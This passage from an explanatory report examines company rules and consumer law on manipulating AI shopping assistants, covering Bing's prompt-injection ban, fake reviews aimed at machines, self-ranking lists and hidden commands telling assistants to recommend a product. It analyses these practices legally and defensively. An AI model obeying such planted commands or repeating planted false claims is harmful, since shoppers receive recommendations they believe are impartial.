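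### Other companies' rules

Microsoft banned prompt injection on web pages before Google changed its definition. Search Engine Land's *Prompt injection added to Bing Webmaster Guidelines* quotes the original rule, under which offending sites could be demoted or removed from Bing. Microsoft expanded the rule when it rewrote the guidelines in February 2026. According to Search Engine Journal, the new version has a full section on prompt injection and AI manipulation, and its rule on keyword stuffing now also covers language engineered to trigger citations or AI responses.

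In the same guidelines, Microsoft recognizes GEO by name and advises site owners to state facts directly and put essential information near the top of the page. Following that advice is also a way to seek citations, so Microsoft has to judge where good practice ends and "artificially engineered language" begins.

OpenAI's *Commerce policies*, updated in September 2026, apply to merchants in its shopping features. They ban fake reviews, fabricated endorsements and misrepresented products, and OpenAI may remove a listing for any reason. They don't mention hidden commands, though the general ban on deceptive activity could cover them. The policies don't apply to someone who plants a comment on Reddit and has no merchant relationship with OpenAI.

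Amazon's ban on fake reviews and Reddit's ban on spam and content manipulation are older rules that cover much of the same conduct. Both apply whether the intended reader is a person or a machine. Perplexity does not appear to publish comparable rules for site owners.

### Evidence that Google enforces its rules

The clearest evidence concerns lists in which companies rank their own product first. In June, search consultant Lily Ray described a first round of measurements. Ray had Claude search an Ahrefs database for Google's AI Overviews on 100 questions of the form "best [category] software", as they stood on April 15, May 15 and June 8. Eighty of the questions produced an AI Overview. Ray then recorded whether each answer cited a company's self-promotional list and whether it recommended that company.

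The answers left the company out in 224 of 323 cases, or 69%. In Ray's examples, they often recommended better-known rivals from the company's own list. The same list could be cited on more than one date, so the 323 cases probably cover fewer than 323 different lists.

In *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, Rijo (2026) reported new figures from Ray in October, again for 100 business software questions. AI Overviews now cited self-ranking lists 38% less often, and 83% of the answers that cited one did not recommend its publisher. If Ray counted the same way both times, the share of cited lists whose publisher was recommended fell from 31% to 17%.

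This fits a deliberate change by Google, but there are other explanations. Ray noted in June that Shopify seemed to be deleting many of its lists, which would also stop Google from citing them. The low recommendation rate also doesn't show that the lists are useless. The Scrunch data that Rijo reported suggest that an obscure company might get even fewer recommendations without one. Ray's figures cover only business software and Google's AI Overviews. Ray also has a commercial interest, having spent much of 2026 working with companies that Google had penalized.

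Ray examined more than 40 sites that began losing traffic from ordinary Google search around January 20, 2026. Many had hundreds or thousands of self-promotional lists, but most had also mass-produced other pages, so the lists may not have caused the losses on their own. According to Growth Memo, several software brands lost between 29% and 49% of their search visibility.

*Vendor listicles gain 38% median traffic since Google's January demotion* (Rijo, 2026) reports a study by the search analyst Kevin Indig in which companies' own lists typically gained traffic after the demotion. Google may have penalized sites that published such lists in bulk while leaving most individual lists alone. If so, a company that publishes one list ranking itself faces little risk in ordinary search, even if AI Overviews no longer recommend the company.

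Google has become more active against spam in general. In *Prediction*, Ray (2026) counted four spam updates in 2026, up from one in 2025. Google also now describes authors with invented names and credentials as deception, which would apply to many of the forged experts in the experiments described earlier.

### Does deceiving an assistant count as deceiving the shopper?

Consumer law protects people, not assistants, but a false claim that passes through an assistant can still mislead the shopper who reads the answer. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects a purchase, and this test does not require the consumer to see the seller's own words.

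American civil fraud law already covers lies that reach the victim through someone else. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of court-made law, a person who lies to a third party can be liable to the eventual victim if they had reason to expect the third party to pass the lie on. A seller who posts a made-up award online for AI assistants to find expects them to repeat it to users. A court would still have to accept that software can count as the third party.

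Fake reviews are an earlier example of deception through software. In 2019 the FTC brought a case against Cure Encapsulations, a supplement company that had bought fake Amazon reviews to keep its average rating high. The FTC treated the reviews as deception of consumers, even though Amazon's software calculated the average and many shoppers presumably looked at that number without reading the fake reviews.

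In 2013, the European Union's highest court ruled that a website's metatags, which search engines read but visitors don't see, can be advertising. In *Belgian Electronic Sorting Technology v Peelaers*, a company had put a competitor's name and product names in its metatags. The court considered it irrelevant that the tags were invisible and addressed to a search engine, because their purpose was to bring people to the company's site. The case concerned competition between businesses, but the same reasoning would make it hard for a seller to argue that text written for an AI assistant is not aimed at shoppers.

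Britain's Fraud Act 2006 more explicitly covers false statements submitted to a system or device that responds without human involvement. Prosecutors would also have to prove dishonesty and an intention to gain or to cause loss, so the act is better suited to prosecuting a fake shop than a boastful product page.

The law is hardest to apply when an AI agent reads a false claim and buys the product without showing the claim to anyone. The shopper may then have no mistaken belief about the product, only a general belief that the agent chose well. The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers and scholars, has proposed model rules that would attribute an assistant's actions to the consumer who uses it. The rules might make it easier to treat a false claim read only by the agent as deception of the consumer, but they are not law.

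### A false review written for machines

Suppose the maker of the Brewline 4 posts a review for assistants to find, in which an invented owner says the machine has run perfectly for five years. This is the easiest of the three cases, because an FTC rule in force since October 2024 bans businesses from writing, buying or selling reviews by people who don't exist or haven't used the product. Courts can impose penalties of more than $50,000 for each knowing violation.

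The FTC rule's definitions may not cover fake reviews hidden where no consumer would see them, such as in a page's metadata. A "consumer review" has to appear on a site or platform whose functions include collecting and displaying such reviews. A "testimonial" is a promotional message that consumers are likely to take for a real customer's opinion. A fake review in metadata might be neither. The FTC could still use the general ban on deception, but fines would usually be harder to get.

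EU law lists submitting false consumer reviews to promote a product as unfair in all circumstances. A regulator doesn't have to show that the review would have misled an average shopper, so it largely doesn't matter whether a person or an AI assistant read it. Britain has a similar ban in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, and the Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court.

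China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law forbids false publicity about a product's performance, user reviews or honours. Publicity for the invented fitness bracelet in the March 2026 broadcast would have violated the law if someone had been selling the bracelet. Fines can reach 2 million yuan, about $280,000. Vendors kept selling the method even though existing law already made it illegal.

### An undisclosed self-ranking list

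American and European law both allow obvious exaggeration, so a company can usually call its own machine the best. But "highest-rated for sciatica" implies that somebody did the rating, so the seller needs evidence for it.

Whether the list breaks disclosure rules depends heavily on where it appears. The FTC's rule on reviews forbids a company from presenting a site it controls as an independent source of opinions about a category that includes its own products. The Brewline's maker would clearly break that rule if it published the list through an "Espresso Testing Institute" that it ran. It probably would not if it published the same list on its blog under its own name, unless it claimed the list was independent.

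European law is similar. A trader may not pretend to be a consumer, or hide the commercial purpose of a message if doing so could affect a purchase. When a company publishes a ranking on its own blog, the purpose may be obvious from the context. But that context can disappear when an assistant repeats the ranking, and the law was not written with that in mind. A court could decide that a company that writes lists mainly for assistants should expect this and put the disclosure in the text itself, though the existing rules don't clearly require it.

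Paying another site to publish the list is harder to excuse. The EU bans paid editorial content that doesn't make the payment clear. In 2020 the FTC settled a case against LendEDU, a website that sold positions in financial product rankings it had promised were objective.

China's Advertising Law requires that consumers be able to recognize an advertisement as one. It also forbids terms such as "best" in advertisements, with some exceptions, so a list that would be acceptable exaggeration in America could be illegal in China even with full disclosure.

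### A hidden command

A hidden instruction to recommend the Brewline is the clearest violation of Bing's rules. It is also the hardest case to fit under consumer law, which mostly deals with claims, because it may contain no false statement about the machine.

The FTC could argue that the practice as a whole deceives shoppers, because they believe the assistant has compared the products. It could also rely on a separate ban on unfair practices, but it would have to show a substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits elsewhere. Shoppers can hardly avoid a command they can't see. Substantial injury might be difficult to prove if they received a decent coffee machine at a normal price, although a small loss can be enough if it affects many people.

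EU law bans practices that fall short of professional diligence and distort the decisions of the average consumer they reach. This general ban seems to fit hidden commands better than the rules on false statements do, because a hidden command reaches shoppers through the recommendation. China's competition law forbids businesses to use technical means to interfere with the normal operation of other companies' online services, and an assistant maker could argue that a hidden command does this.

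Regulators could more easily act against the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft described, because the seller addresses a person directly. They could call the button's label misleading without deciding how the law treats assistants.

### Who is liable?

The seller is the main target under all these laws, even if it hires an agency. The merchant terms of OpenAI (2026) also hold merchants who send it product data responsible for their agents' actions, and require them to cover OpenAI's costs if somebody else sues over their content. The terms cap OpenAI's own liability at $1,000, but this cap binds only the merchant and doesn't apply to a shopper who bought a bad product.

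A GEO vendor can be liable too, especially if it writes the false text itself. The FTC's rule covers anyone who sells fake reviews, Britain's act bans offering fake-review services to traders, and China's competition law forbids organizing fake reviews for other businesses. In the EU, a person acting on a trader's behalf counts as a trader. A company that only supplies writing software faces less legal risk. In 2024 the FTC issued an order against Rytr, whose AI tool could generate detailed fake reviews, but withdrew it in December 2025. The FTC was still policing fake reviews themselves, and that same month it warned ten companies about possible violations of its review rule.

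Host sites have more protection. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally shields sites such as Reddit from liability for what their users write. EU law protects a host unless it knows about illegal content and fails to act quickly, or took an active part in promoting that content. Britain goes further and requires sites that publish consumer reviews to take reasonable steps against fake ones. Google and Amazon promised the British regulator in 2025 that they would do more against fake reviews. It is less certain whether the British duties apply to a forum thread where owners discuss espresso machines.

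The assistant maker's position is the least settled. Section 230 protects a company that passes on other people's content, but an assistant writes its own sentences. When an agent turns an advertiser's planted sentence into "highly recommended", its maker has a weaker claim to that protection. A shopper would still need a legal basis to sue, and an honest mistake in free advice often doesn't provide one. The EU's new product liability rules, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, cover software, but only for harm such as injury or damaged property, not for $200 wasted on a poor coffee machine.

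A shop that runs its own assistant will find it harder to deny responsibility for what the assistant says. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave wrong information about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The error did not come from planted text, and the decision does not bind other courts, but a court could apply the same reasoning to a retailer whose assistant repeats a seller's false claim to have won an award.
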